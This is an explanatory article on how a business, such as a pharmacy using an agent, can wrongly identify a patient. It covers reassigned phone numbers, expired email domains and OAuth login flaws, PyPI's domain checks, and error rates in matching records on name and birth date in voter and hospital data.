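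The answer depends on which date the caller enters. Suppose Dolan confirmed her number in March 2023 and gave it up in June 2025, and the man across town got it that September. If the pharmacy enters the March date, the database returns "yes", and the agent should stop treating the number as hers. If the pharmacy enters a date in October 2025, the database returns "no", because nobody has disconnected the number since then. That answer is accurate but useless, since the man already had the number by October.

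A pharmacy could easily make this mistake. The FCC tells callers to use the date they obtained the person's consent, or a date when they were reasonably certain the person could still be reached at that number. But *Reassigned Number Database*, by Interactive Marketing Solutions, a company that checks numbers for other businesses, describes the query as running from "the last successful called date". A call can look successful even when a stranger answers. If the pharmacy's agent chats with the man in October and the pharmacy's software then logs the number as confirmed, every later query will start too late to detect that the number changed hands.

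Companies report disconnections by the 15th of each month, and the database includes them by the 17th, according to the legal news site JD Supra. A disconnection should therefore appear within about a month, before the 45-day wait ends and the number can go to a new customer. This timing holds only if companies respect the wait and report properly. In March 2026 the FCC was asking whether they do either for numbers they hand out on short "trials".

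Interactive Marketing Solutions says the database contained 480 million numbers after almost three years of operation. That implies well over 100 million disconnections a year, which is consistent with the higher estimate from the FCC's counts. However, the 480 million figure comes from a vendor and presumably includes numbers that robocallers used and dropped.

A 2025 rule in India requires banks and payment apps to check their customers' numbers at least once a week against the Mobile Number Revocation List, which contains numbers that phone companies have permanently disconnected. An Indian bank should therefore learn of a revoked number soon after it is listed, whereas a US pharmacy that never checks the US database can keep texting Dolan's old number for years. The bank still needs to know when its customer registered the number. Otherwise it might cut off a new holder who registered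 it after the earlier customer gave it up.

Neither the database nor the Indian list shows who holds a number now. Dolan's old number may be listed as disconnected even if no one new holds it, which is why the FCC's rules describe "permanently disconnected" as more accurate than "reassigned".

A number that isn't listed may also have passed to someone else, because people can hand over a phone without disconnecting the line. An employer might give a departing worker's phone to the replacement, or a mother might give hers to her son and keep paying the bill. In some countries this is common. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) examines people in Kenya and Tanzania who use SIM cards registered to somebody else. It also cites research from Bangladesh, where people customarily bought SIM cards together with the handset. The cards often changed hands there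 without any formal record, so even a register of every number's legal holder would often give the wrong name.

### What a texted code proves

Many businesses would check Dolan's number by texting it a one-time code, and the man across town would return it correctly. A correct code rules out someone who has forged the number as the sender, but it doesn't show that the person returning it is the one who returned a code from the same number in 2023. Lee and Narayanan conclude that online services should stop treating a correct code as proof that they have the right user.

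A code is more useful together with the database. If the man returns a correct code but the database shows that the number has been disconnected since March 2023, when Dolan last confirmed it, he may well be a stranger. If the database shows no disconnection since then, a correct code is reasonable evidence that the person texting has the same phone line Dolan had. But her nephew might be holding the phone, or she might have given him both the phone and the line. The pharmacy also has to keep the date Dolan last confirmed the number, and many systems may store only a tick that marks the number as verified, which becomes less reliable as time passes.

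If the database returns "yes", sending another code would give the agent another false reason to trust the man, because he will return it correctly. It would be safer to ask whether this is still Ruth Dolan's number, without mentioning any medicine. Most people who have innocently inherited a number will say no, but an abusive former partner who waited months to get it will say yes. The agent can therefore rely on the answer only if it is no.

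The pharmacy then has to reach Dolan in a way that doesn't depend on the old number. The obvious choice is the email address in her file, if that is still hers.

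## What happens when a domain or an email address passes to someone else?

Whoever holds a domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, can receive all the mail sent to it. Suppose the email address in Ruth Dolan's pharmacy file is at a domain she registered for her pottery studio. She closes the studio and stops paying for the domain, and a few months later a stranger registers it for about $8. If the pharmacy then emails Dolan to ask whether her phone number has changed, the stranger can answer.

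### How a domain gets a new holder

People rent domains, usually for a year or more at a time, through companies called registrars. *Domain-Z*, a 2016 study by Lever, Walls and colleagues, describes what happens when the holder stops paying. For endings such as .com and .net, the registrar has to warn the holder about a month before the registration expires, again a week before, and once more within five days after. It usually deletes the domain within 45 days of expiry, and the website and email normally stop working. The old holder then has 30 days to buy the domain back at a higher price, and five days after that anyone can register it. National endings such as .uk have their own rules, and some give the old holder less time.

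The warnings don't always reach anyone, because some holders have given the registrar a contact address at the expiring domain. Infoblox, a company that runs internet directory services and studies threats to them, wrote in August 2026 that it had lost one of its own domains through missed renewals in a large collection. The new owner first asked for $40,000 to return it and now asks for more than $52,000.

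The new holder gets the mail because whoever controls a domain chooses which server accepts its mail. When the pharmacy writes to Dolan, its software looks up that server in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The server can accept mail for every possible name at the domain, so the new holder doesn't need to know that Dolan's address began with "ruth". WeLiveSecurity (2018) described how a team led by Gabor Szathmari did this with six expired domains, some of which had belonged to Australian law firms, and forwarded all the incoming mail to a service the team controlled.

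The stranger who gets Dolan's mail also gets the password resets. The stranger goes to a shop where Dolan has an account, clicks "forgot password" and opens the link that arrives. This passes the shop's check, which tests whether the person can read mail at Dolan's address.

All of an organisation's email addresses may use a single domain. According to Outpost24's *How to track down your expired domain names before hackers do*, the ethical hacker Inti De Ceukelaire paid €8 each for 107 expired domains that had belonged to Belgian police zones, hospitals and social services. The domains gave him access to 848 professional email addresses. Krebs on Security reported that someone had stolen payment records for nearly 24,000 customers of WeLeakInfo, a service that sold leaked passwords. The thief said this was possible because the FBI had let one of the service's domains expire.

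Dolan could lose her mail even if she kept paying for her domain. A domain's DNS records name the servers that accept its mail, and those servers are often under another company's domain. watchTowr's *The Perils of Expired Domains* describes organisations whose records still listed an old mail server under a domain that had since expired. Nobody had noticed, because the mail went on to the next server on the list. Anyone who registered the expired domain could have received the mail before it reached that next server.

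### The trust that comes with the name

Lever and colleagues call the reputation that passes to a domain's new holder "residual trust". People keep their bookmarks, businesses keep an address marked as verified, and software keeps contacting the server it was built to contact, because of how a previous holder used the name. A bad reputation can pass on too. In 2013 the makers of the Christian film *Unstoppable* bought a domain to promote it, and Facebook blocked the site because an earlier holder had used the domain for spam.

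To estimate how often people exploit this trust, Lever and colleagues compared 179 million expired domains, most of which had expired between 2009 and 2015, with eight public blacklists and with laboratory records of the domains that malicious software tries to contact. Of the expired domains, 27,758 appeared on the blacklists only after they expired, and 238,279 appeared in the laboratory records only after they expired.

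The study counts both groups as malicious re-registrations. That label fits the blacklisted domains, but it is less certain for the domains that malware contacted, since the paper calls such contact "an indicator, not a guarantee" of abuse. Only 1.4% of the domains in this second group appeared on a blacklist. Lever and colleagues take this as a sign that blacklists are slow to reflect changes of ownership, though the figure would also be low if many of the domains were harmless. The blacklisted domains appeared on a list an average of 692 days after they expired. By then a domain may have changed owners several times, and its latest owner may have chosen it more for its low price than for its old reputation.

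A business that relies on email addresses would like to know when a domain has changed hands, but registration records are hard to search in bulk and often hide the holder's name. Lever and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, Alembic, that looks for a handover in DNS data alone. For any given date, it takes seven days of records from before and seven from after, and adds up three scores, each between 0 and 1:

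- **Servers.** The score is 1 minus the number of server addresses that appear in both periods, divided by the number that appear in either. A complete change scores 1.
- **Lookups.** The score is 1 minus the p-value of a t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ, applied to the daily number of lookups.
- **Administration.** The domain's main name server and its listed contact address each count for half, scored in the same way as the servers.

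The dates with the highest totals are the most likely dates of a handover. The researchers had 17,838 known changes of ownership to test this on, but only about a quarter fell within a period for which Alembic had enough records. Alembic would have difficulty with a potter's domain that few computers look up. It might also give a high score to a business that merely moved to a new hosting company.

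### Who still connects to an expired domain?

Blacklists show what new holders do with a domain, but not who still trusts it. *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) investigated this by registering 201 expired domains, at a total cost of $1,464.64, and recording their traffic. Most were domains with more than a million past lookups that professional "dropcatchers", who register valuable names within seconds of release, had passed over. Over four months in 2019, the study's servers received 651 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses.

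Programs that scan for weaknesses visit every server on the internet, so the researchers also ran 52 "placebo" servers with no domain name. Nobody could have reached these through trust in a name, so the researchers counted any address that contacted one as a bot. They used further tests to identify bots that had missed the placebos.

At least half of the IP addresses that made web requests seemed to belong to people or programs still trying to reach the domain's previous holder. Nearly all of these addresses visited just a few domains. One, which had helped file-sharing programs find each other, received requests from 2.5 million addresses, and another had served a tool that tracks the use of university computer rooms. On more than 95% of the domains, over 95% of the visiting addresses looked like bots.

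Traffic to a former sports news site died away in less than a month, presumably because readers saw that the news had gone, but it held steady throughout on several domains that programs used. A program such as the pharmacy's reminder service carries on until somebody changes it. Phone apps have the same problem. *Dead Domains, Living Data* (2026) examines which identifiers Android apps send to domains as these lapse or change hands, and points out that users cannot see which servers an app contacts.

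However, the number of visitors is a poor guide to the danger for someone like Dolan. Her old domain might receive only three emails a month and look dead by So and colleagues' measure, but one of those emails could name her epilepsy drug. *Expired Domain Dumpster Diving*, which is closer to her case, followed five expired domains for six weeks and found that the captured data could be used to get into the previous owners' accounts.

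### Re-registration in 2025 and 2026

Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, roughly a fifth of all new registrations. *Echoes of the Past*, a February 2026 MADWeb security workshop paper by Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, reports 1.5 million in 32 days of summer 2025, or about 46,600 a day. The two counts are not independent, because the paper uses Infoblox data and two of its authors work there.

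Their totals also differ. According to the paper, re-registrations made up only 1% of 144.6 million new registrations. That total would mean 4.5 million new domains a day, more than ten times what Infoblox's later figures imply. It probably includes something other than new domains, so the estimate of one fifth is more believable.

Infoblox's business customers looked up 66,000 of the 1.5 million domains after they had changed hands, and the researchers classed 9,171 of these as malicious. Most of the newly discovered malicious domains were gambling sites, whose operators want the old site's visitors and have no use for its owner's identity. *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware* (Paganini, 2026) describes a criminal group with more than 10,000 domains that has 24% of them in use on the day it registers them and 76% within a week.

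None of these studies counted how many of the domains had once been used for personal email. The figures show that someone else may well register a lapsed domain, but not how often the new owner reads the previous owner's mail.

### When the old holder keeps the proof

When a domain passes to someone else, the previous holder can also still have a valid web certificate for it. A certificate authority issues this file once an applicant has shown control of the domain, and the file lets a site prove to a browser that it is the site named in the address bar. An old certificate could therefore help the previous holder impersonate the new owner's site.

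*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) uses "zombie" for a link to a domain that outlasts the ownership under which it was created. The study followed 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains over about six months and found 675,000 zombies. Half of these stayed valid for 75 days or more after the registration ended, and certificate authorities cancelled only 4.3% early. Months later, servers were still presenting more than 192,000 of them, including 7,300 for domains that somebody had already registered again. The old holder could use such a certificate to impersonate the new holder, but would also have to steer visitors to the old server. The study did not establish that anyone had done this.

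The same study covered two other systems that rely on domains. Maven Central, a public store of Java software, lets people publish under a name derived from their domain. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) links domains to cryptocurrency wallets. Its older method records the link permanently on a blockchain, while its newer one looks it up in DNS each time.

| System | When it checks who controls the domain | Share of links that were zombies |
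|---|---|---|
| Web certificates (new domains only) | Once, but the certificate expires, mostly after 90 days | 2.7% |
| Maven Central | Once | 15% |
| ENS, older method | Once | 24% |
| ENS, newer method | At every use | None |

Maven Central has had twenty years to accumulate zombies and the certificate sample only months, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The two ENS methods make a better comparison because they do the same job. Since late 2025, more than 10,000 links made by the newer method have lost the DNS record behind them, and each stopped working when its record disappeared. All of them would still be valid under the older method.

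Most customer files, like Maven Central, rely on a check made once. Dolan once clicked a link in an email, and the pharmacy has treated the address as hers ever since. At Maven Central, new software appeared under 214 publishers' names after their domains were re-registered. Telling whether the old publisher or a newcomer had published it would require comparing the signing keys.

### How a bought domain opened a dead company's accounts

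A second login check may stop someone from taking over an account by password reset. But in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google’s OAuth Flaw* (January 2025), Dylan Ayrey described a method that involves no password. Ayrey, who runs Truffle Security, a firm that searches for leaked credentials, bought the domain of a failed startup and recreated its employees' addresses as new Google accounts. He couldn't read their old emails. But when he used "Sign in with Google" at services the startup had used, he got into former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, as well as personnel systems that held tax documents and social security numbers.

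When a user clicks the button, Google sends the service a set of statements about them, called claims. Suppose the startup had an employee named Priya, and the buyer of the domain has just recreated her address.

| Claim | What it contains | What the service receives when the buyer signs in |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | The user's email address | Priya's address, as before |
| `hd` (hosted domain) | The organisation's domain | The startup's domain, as before |
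| `sub` (subject identifier) | A value that Google issues for one account | A new value, because this is a new account |

A service that checks only the first two claims can't distinguish the buyer from Priya. Google has correctly authenticated the buyer as someone who controls the address today. The error is in the service's own records, which still link that address to Priya.

OpenID Connect, the login standard that the button follows, has a rule that would have prevented this. A service may rely only on the combination of the issuer, which is the login provider, and the subject identifier as a lasting identifier for a user. The service needs both because a subject identifier is unique only within one provider, so two providers could give the same one to different people. A provider must never reassign a subject identifier, but the standard expressly allows an email address to belong to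 different users at different times. The pair of issuer and subject identifier therefore meets NIST's condition for an identifier, which phone numbers fail.

### Why services used the email address anyway

Ayrey's explanation is that the subject identifier is unreliable in practice. He quotes an unnamed staff engineer at a major technology company as saying that it changes in about 0.04% of Google logins, which had affected "hundreds of users last week". Those figures suggest the company handles roughly a million Google logins a week. If it had followed the rule strictly, hundreds of people a week would have been locked out or given an empty new account.

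The quotation gives no cause for the changes. An administrator might have deleted an employee's account and recreated it. Or the address might have passed to a new person, in which case the changed identifier was a correct warning. Google told SecurityWeek that it had no evidence that the identifier was anything other than permanent and unique (*Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*). Neither side has offered data that would settle the matter.

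The engineer's figure, even if right, is a weak reason to ignore the identifier. A service could let people in when the address and identifier both match, and ask for further proof when only the address does. At 0.04%, one login in 2,500 would need that proof. Ayrey writes that services cannot protect themselves unless Google adds new claims, which seems too strong for individual accounts.

Ayrey's argument is stronger for the hosted domain. Many services let anyone with an address at a company's domain join that company's workspace. Someone who buys the domain can therefore join as a new colleague, and their new subject identifier raises no suspicion because new colleagues are supposed to have one. Some services then show the buyer a list of all the users, and the buyer can recreate each of their addresses. Ayrey asked Google for two permanent identifiers, one for the user and one for the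 organisation's workspace. The subject identifier is already supposed to identify the user permanently, but it can't identify the workspace.

### What Google changed

Google closed Ayrey's report as "won't fix" on 2 October 2024, two days after he sent it. It reopened the report in December, ten days after a security conference accepted his talk, and paid him $1,337. Ayrey says Google told him it was working on a fix.

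In public, however, Google first told SecurityWeek that the risk came from customers who shut down without deleting their accounts at other services, and recommended that they close their domains properly. It then said no fix was necessary, because the subject identifier "is the immutable identifier that the researcher is calling for". The change SecurityWeek reported was to the documentation, which now tells developers always to use the subject identifier, not the email address, as a unique identifier. Ayrey's post still says there is no fix.

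Google's instructions are sound, but neither helps Priya. The founders of a bankrupt company have little reason to spend their last week closing Slack accounts, and she can't make a service change how it recognises its users. As Ayrey points out, employees can no longer protect their own data once they have left.

Ayrey's headline figure of ten million vulnerable accounts is a rough estimate. He found more than 100,000 failed startups' domains for sale, assumed that each company had employed ten people over its lifetime and used ten services, and multiplied the three numbers. He logged in to accounts through only one domain, so nobody knows how many of the others would give access to any. The calculation also leaves out his own estimate that only half of startups use Google for email. On the same assumptions, the ten million accounts would belong to about a million people.

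### Addresses that a mail provider gives out again

Most people have their email with a large provider such as Gmail, whose domain is not going to expire. But the provider could still close an unused account and let someone else take the address. Gruss and others, cited by So and colleagues, found that attackers could reactivate specific expired addresses at a free-mail provider. This shows that the danger is real, but not how many addresses providers reissue.

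Domain checks will not catch this, because the domain has not changed hands. A service that uses the provider's login button would at least receive a new subject identifier. The pharmacy only sends mail to the address, so it would have no sign of the change unless the provider gave notice that it had recycled the mailbox.

### How the Python Package Index deals with expired domains

Lapsed domains are easier to catch because they go through a public waiting period before someone else can register them. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) explains how the Python Package Index, where programmers publish code for others to install, uses that period. Such an attack had already happened in 2022, when somebody bought the expired domain linked to a package called ctx and used it to spread malware (TechRadar, *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*).

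PyPI checks its users' email domains for status changes every day and queries an outside service about them every 30 days. When a domain enters the redemption period, in which only the old holder can buy it back, PyPI marks every address at that domain as unverified and refuses to send password resets there. Redemption lasts 30 days and release takes another five, so a query every 30 days should find a lapsed domain before a stranger can register it. By August 2025, PyPI had marked more than 1,800 addresses as unverified, about 1,500 of them in its first sweep.

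With this method, nobody has to find out who the new holder is, because PyPI acts before there is one. It also avoids a problem with the US database of reassigned phone numbers, where a caller who enters the wrong date gets a useless answer. The inconvenience to honest users is small, since someone who forgot to renew a domain and then bought it back would presumably just have to confirm the address again.

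PyPI says its checks are not foolproof. They don't detect a domain that changes hands without expiring, because PyPI assumes that the two parties have agreed to the transfer. They may well have, but a founder who sells the startup's domain doesn't usually ask for Priya's agreement. The checks might also miss domains sold at auction, which PyPI doesn't mention. According to Infoblox, registrars auction some expiring domains before they go back to the registry. A domain sold that way might never enter redemption, in which case PyPI would go on trusting its addresses.

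For these cases, PyPI relies on a second login check, which every account active since the start of 2024 must have. It also advises people whose only address is at their own domain to add another from a large provider. It warns that other evidence of identity may depend on the same lapsed address. During account recovery, PyPI may ask people to prove that they control their accounts on other services, but whoever now holds the domain may already have reset those accounts' passwords.

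The pharmacy could easily copy PyPI's check, which would detect that Dolan's studio domain had lapsed. Her phone might not help, though, because if the number was also the studio's, she probably gave it up in the same month as the domain. The pharmacy would then most likely fall back on asking for her name and date of birth.

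## How often does matching on name and birth date pick the wrong person?

If Ruth Dolan no longer has her old phone number or email address, the pharmacy's agent has to find her file from what she tells it, usually her name and date of birth. How often this leads to somebody else's file depends mostly on how many people the files cover. The figures in *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) suggest that, of 104 million votes cast in the 2012 US presidential election, roughly one in 70 came from someone who shared a first name, last name and date of birth with another voter. In a random sample of a million of those voters, the rate would be about one in 7,000.

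These figures cover only cases where different people share a name and birth date. Records also contain mistakes, and people change their names, so a search can miss the right file as well as find a wrong one. Record linkage is the statistical term for deciding whether two records describe the same person when they share no unique identifier.

### How agreement turns into odds

Most methods go back to Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, who worked at Canada's national statistics office. Their model compares two records one field at a time and needs two probabilities for each field:

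- **m** is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people marry.
- **u** is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people, in other words by coincidence.

When a field agrees, the odds that the records belong to the same person are multiplied by m/u. When it disagrees, they are multiplied by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which lowers them. A missing field leaves them unchanged.

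Suppose the pharmacy has a million patients and exactly one record is Dolan's. Before we compare any details, the odds that a given record is hers are about 1 to 1,000,000. The values below are invented but plausible. They assume that one person in a thousand has her surname and that patients' birth dates are spread evenly over 70 years, or 25,550 days.

| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Odds that the record is Dolan's |
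|---|---|---|---|---|
| None compared yet | | | | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | About 1 to 1,050 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 1/25,550 | About 24,800 | About 24 to 1 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | About 47 to 1 |

Odds of 47 to 1 mean there is about a 98% chance that the record is hers. Most of the evidence comes from her date of birth, and her sex adds very little because half of all strangers share it.

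If one person in a hundred had Dolan's surname, u would be 0.01 and the final odds would fall to about 4.7 to 1, a probability of 82%. The same three details would still agree, but nearly one such record in five would belong to someone else. Software that uses one average value of u for all surnames will therefore overestimate the chance of a correct match for people with common ones. Fellegi and Sunter allowed for this by giving each common surname its own value of u.

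The model can also miss the right record. If Dolan married and the pharmacy still has her under her earlier surname, the surnames don't match, which multiplies the odds that the record is hers by about 0.05. Even with a matching date of birth and sex, the odds are about 400 to 1 against, and the software would most likely treat her as a new patient.

### Two limits and a band in the middle

Fellegi and Sunter's rule for matching records uses an upper and a lower score threshold. It links pairs of records that score above the upper threshold, keeps apart pairs that score below the lower one, and labels the rest "possible links", which a person has to examine.

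The user sets separate limits on the chance of linking the records of two different people and the chance of failing to link two records of the same person, and these limits determine the thresholds. Of all the rules that meet both limits, their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided. This mattered to them because manual checking was expensive, and they doubted that linkage was worth doing if many pairs were left undecided. A user who tolerates enough error can leave no pairs undecided, which is in effect what a customer database does when it returns only its best match.

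People can be good at resolving the middle band, though they are not perfect. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* gives the examples of recognising that Beth is short for Elizabeth, or that 31 December 1999 is only a day from 1 January 2000. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of reviewers checked 62,000 pairs of patient records. They disagreed on 3.9% of the record pairs, and a third reviewer had to decide.

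### Twins, households and people called June

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the fields are independent both among pairs of records that belong to the same person and among pairs that belong to different people. For example, two different people who share a surname must be no more likely to share an address than two who don't. Fellegi and Sunter explicitly assumed this independence to keep the number of probabilities manageable, but the assumption is often false for real people.

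Suppose Dolan has a twin sister who is also a patient and uses the same surname. Both sisters' records match Dolan's surname, date of birth and sex, so the model gives each record odds of 47 to 1, although only one can be hers. If the sisters live together, comparing addresses greatly raises the odds for both records but doesn't help tell them apart.

Matching can also confuse a father and son who share a name if their records wrongly show the same birth date. In seven states, Goel and colleagues found a significant number of voters who appeared to share a first name, last name, birth date and address with someone else. Many of these pairs had different suffixes, such as "Jr." and "Sr.", so the researchers suspected this error and left those states out of their main analysis.

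Birth dates are also less evenly spread than the example assumes. More Americans are born in autumn than in other seasons, and more on weekdays than at weekends. Clerks distort the spread more when they enter the first of the month because they don't know the day. Goel and colleagues found first-of-the-month birth dates on 14% of vote records, where an even spread would give about 3%. If the pharmacy's files had the same pattern, two strangers would share a recorded birth date over a third more often than the example allows.

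A larger u could fix that problem. Birth dates that depend on the name are harder to deal with. Voters called June were disproportionately born in June, and many Josefinas were born on 19 March, the name day. First names also go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name tend to be similar in age. For people who share a name, agreement on the birth date is therefore weaker evidence than it is in the model.

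### The birthday problem in a voter list

Two hundred people on file with the same name form 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 ÷ 2). If each pair has a 1 in 25,550 chance of sharing a full date of birth, the expected number of pairs that do is about 0.78, and the chance of at least one is slightly better than even. This is a version of the birthday problem, the result that a room of 23 people probably contains two with the same birthday.

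Doubling the number of people with the same name roughly quadruples the number of pairs who could share a birth date. Matches are also more likely when a name was popular only briefly. If parents used the name for only 20 years, the same 200 people would have 7,300 possible birth dates, and the expected number of matching pairs would rise to about 2.7.

The risk for any one person is much smaller. If the birth dates are spread over 70 years, each of the 200 people has about a 0.8% chance of sharing one with another person in the group. A clerk who looks up one customer a week might therefore never come across a coincidence, but an agent that serves the whole country will come across them regularly.

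Matching on name and year of birth, without the full birth date, quickly produces absurd results. Pettigrew and Komisarchik (2017), in *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations*, searched voter data this way. The results made it appear that Vice President Mike Pence had registered eight times and cast seven ballots across six states in November 2016, but the records belonged to different people.

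Researchers who look for people voting twice have to subtract coincidences like these. McDonald and Levitt (2008), whose work Goel and colleagues describe and extend, found 884 pairs of votes with the same full name and date of birth in New Jersey's 2004 election. They simulated how many pairs chance would produce, drawing each voter's year of birth from the ages of all voters and treating every day of the year as equally likely. They concluded that between 300 and 500 people had voted twice.

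The simulation underestimated how often people match by chance because it did not account for changes in the popularity of first names over time. Goel and colleagues instead grouped voters by first name, last name and year of birth. In a group of n people, they expected chance to produce about n(n − 1)/2 × Σp² pairs with the same birthday, where p is the probability that someone with that first name was born on a given day of the year, and Σp² is the sum of p² over all days. They subtracted this expected number from the actual number of pairs in each group, then added up the differences with a small correction.

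Their main sample contained 763,133 matching pairs. They estimated that 21,724 of these were double votes, so about 97% of the pairs were two different people. McDonald and Levitt's method, applied to the same sample, would have given about 200,000 double votes. The newer estimate, scaled up to the whole country, is one double vote for every 4,000 voters.

Even that may be too high, because officials sometimes record a vote against the wrong name. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because a poll manager's mistake led his mother to sign the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration. Goel and colleagues calculated that a clerical error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes, and they found a rate of about 1% in an audit of Philadelphia records. They warn that the rate in one city can't be assumed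 to hold for the whole country.

### Why the same match can be 74% right or 0.5% right

The odds that two records belong to the same person before they are compared matter as much as the comparison. Voter lists show this clearly. In 2012 a group of states called the Interstate Crosscheck Program compared their voter lists and flagged registrations in different states with the same first name, last name and date of birth. Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs that involved Iowa. For 34,900 of them, both states had the last four digits of the voter's social security number, which two different people would share only about once in 10,000 cases.

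| Iowa pairs with the same name and date of birth | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| All 34,900 pairs of registrations | 25,987 (74%) | 8,913 (26%) |
| The 1,483 pairs in which both registrations were used to vote | 7 (0.5%) | 1,476 (99.5%) |

Both rows use the same matching rule. Americans often leave an old registration behind when they move, so two registrations with the same name and birth date usually belong to one person. But hardly anybody votes twice, so when both registrations were used to vote, the match is almost always a coincidence.

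The pharmacy could make the same mistake. Suppose it buys a local rival and merges the two patient lists. Because many people will have used both shops, most matches on name and birth date will be right. If the agent applies the same rule to messages from people who have mostly never been customers, a much larger share of its matches will be wrong.

Acting on matches can do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. An Indiana law required officials to cancel a voter registration if another state had a newer one with the same name and date of birth. In the Iowa data, among pairs of registrations known to belong to the same person, only the older one was used to vote in 2,542 cases, and both were used in seven. Cancelling the older registrations would have impeded more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote prevented.

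In those 2,542 cases the match was correct, and the mistake would have been to assume that the older record was obsolete. That assumption can be wrong because states use the date field differently and some people move away and come back. The pharmacy would have the same problem if it correctly recognised two files as Dolan's but kept the wrong address.

The ratio also leaves out pairs of different people who shared a name and birth date. In another 1,678 pairs, only the person with the older registration voted, and in 1,476 pairs both people did. If officials had cancelled the older registration in those cases as well, they would have impeded more than 800 legitimate votes per double vote. They could easily have made this mistake, because about 65% of all the Iowa pairs lacked at least one of the social security numbers needed to tell whether the two registrations belonged to the same person.

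States still use automated checks of this general kind. A 2026 examination of a Department of Homeland Security program that searches for possible noncitizen voters found that 22% of the people it flagged were citizens (News From The States, *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters*, 2026). Both outdated citizenship records and mistaken identity can cause such errors, so the 22% is not a false-match rate.

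### False and missed matches in patient records

Hospitals usually match records on more than a name and a birth date, and their error rates vary widely. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* used data from children's intensive care units to test how England's health service linked hospital records. The method had a false-match rate of 0.2% and a missed-match rate of 4.1%. The missed matches made returning children look like new patients, so the readmission rate came out 3.8% too low. The researchers expected more errors in the national data, where record-keeping is worse.

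In Indiana, Barboi and colleagues tested a version of the Fellegi–Sunter model on four databases. The model could compare social security numbers, phone numbers and addresses as well as names and birth dates. It found only 70% of the true matches in the age group where it did worst. When the results were split by sex, as many as one in five of its proposed matches were wrong. The results were weakest for newborn records and a national list of deaths, where more fields were missing or inconsistent.

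The Fellegi–Sunter method of matching records can fail completely when there are very few fields to compare. It failed in *Exploring the Complexity of Real‐World Health Data Record Linkage*, a study that linked a cancer registry to insurance claims, because nearly all the pairs received similar scores. The study's best alternative, a machine-learning method called gradient boosting, proposed 213 links, of which 49 were wrong, and missed 19% of the true links.

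A single accuracy figure can hide many wrong matches. *Data linkage in medical research* points out that pairs of different people usually far outnumber pairs of the same person. In a file of a million people, a test that correctly rejects 99.9% of strangers would still accept about a thousand of them. Two more useful measures are the share of proposed matches that are right and the share of true matches that the system finds.

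Improving one of these figures usually worsens the other. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* (2026) compared ways of finding patients shared by two Los Angeles hospital groups, Cedars-Sinai and UCLA Health. The researchers ran a commercial machine-learning tool at three settings on data from 849,157 patients. Reviewers then checked a sample of the matches by hand.

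| Score needed for a match | Patients matched | Matches that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 9% | 100% |
| 95 | 27% | 99.4% |
| 90 | 29% | 98.7% |

Lowering the score from 98 to 95 seems worthwhile, because it tripled the number of matches and few of the extra ones were wrong. The next step had a much worse trade-off. It added about 17,000 patients, but the estimated number of false matches rose by about 1,800, so very roughly one in ten of the additional matches was wrong. The margins of error are wide enough that the true share could be quite different. This higher error rate isn't visible in the overall figure of 98.7%, which averages the doubtful new matches with all the easy ones.

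### Who gets missed

Matching errors affect some groups more than others. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, report that systematic reviews have repeatedly found more missed matches among vulnerable and hard-to-reach people. The chance of a missed match varies with age, gender, ethnicity, deprivation and health. In the English hospital data, Black, Asian and other ethnic minority patients were more affected by errors, as were patients with incomplete records.

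Some matching errors have ordinary causes. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* lists typing errors, missing values, changes of address and surnames that change on marriage. The more often someone moves, the more likely their records are to disagree. Barboi and colleagues add hyphenated surnames and names that don't fit a form's first-name and last-name fields.

In Brazil, researchers linked birth records to a database of 100 million people who had applied for social programmes or were related to applicants. They linked 39.4% of the records for 2001 and 80.2% of those for 2015. According to *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research*, the people whose records linked tended to be better educated and were more likely to live in cities and to be White. Some of the missing links may reflect unregistered births, which no matching method could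 have found.

Barboi and colleagues measured such differences directly, but their figures for race are hard to interpret. Their abstract gives 85% as the lowest share of true matches found for any racial group, while their results section gives 58%. The higher figure is more plausible, because the paper's lowest combined score for any racial group is 0.85, and a group with only 58% of its true matches found could not have scored above 0.73. The clearest differences in the paper are between databases. White, Black and Asian patients all had worse results in the newborn records than in the main hospital network, which suggests that poor record-keeping was a large part of the problem.

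The unfairness comes from false matches as well as missed ones. In communities where many people share a few surnames, two people are more likely to have the same name and birth date, so software that relies on an average u (the probability that different people's records agree by chance) will link the wrong people more often. Lowering the threshold to find more of their records would produce more false matches among the same people. Better information helps reduce both errors, while changing the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

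### Can language models match records better?

Language models can help match records because they are good at recognising that two differently written names may refer to the same thing. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes a program called fuzzylink, which uses a large commercial model to label some pairs as matches or non-matches and then extends those labels to the whole dataset. *EnsembleLink* (2026) uses smaller open models that run on an ordinary computer and need no labelled examples.

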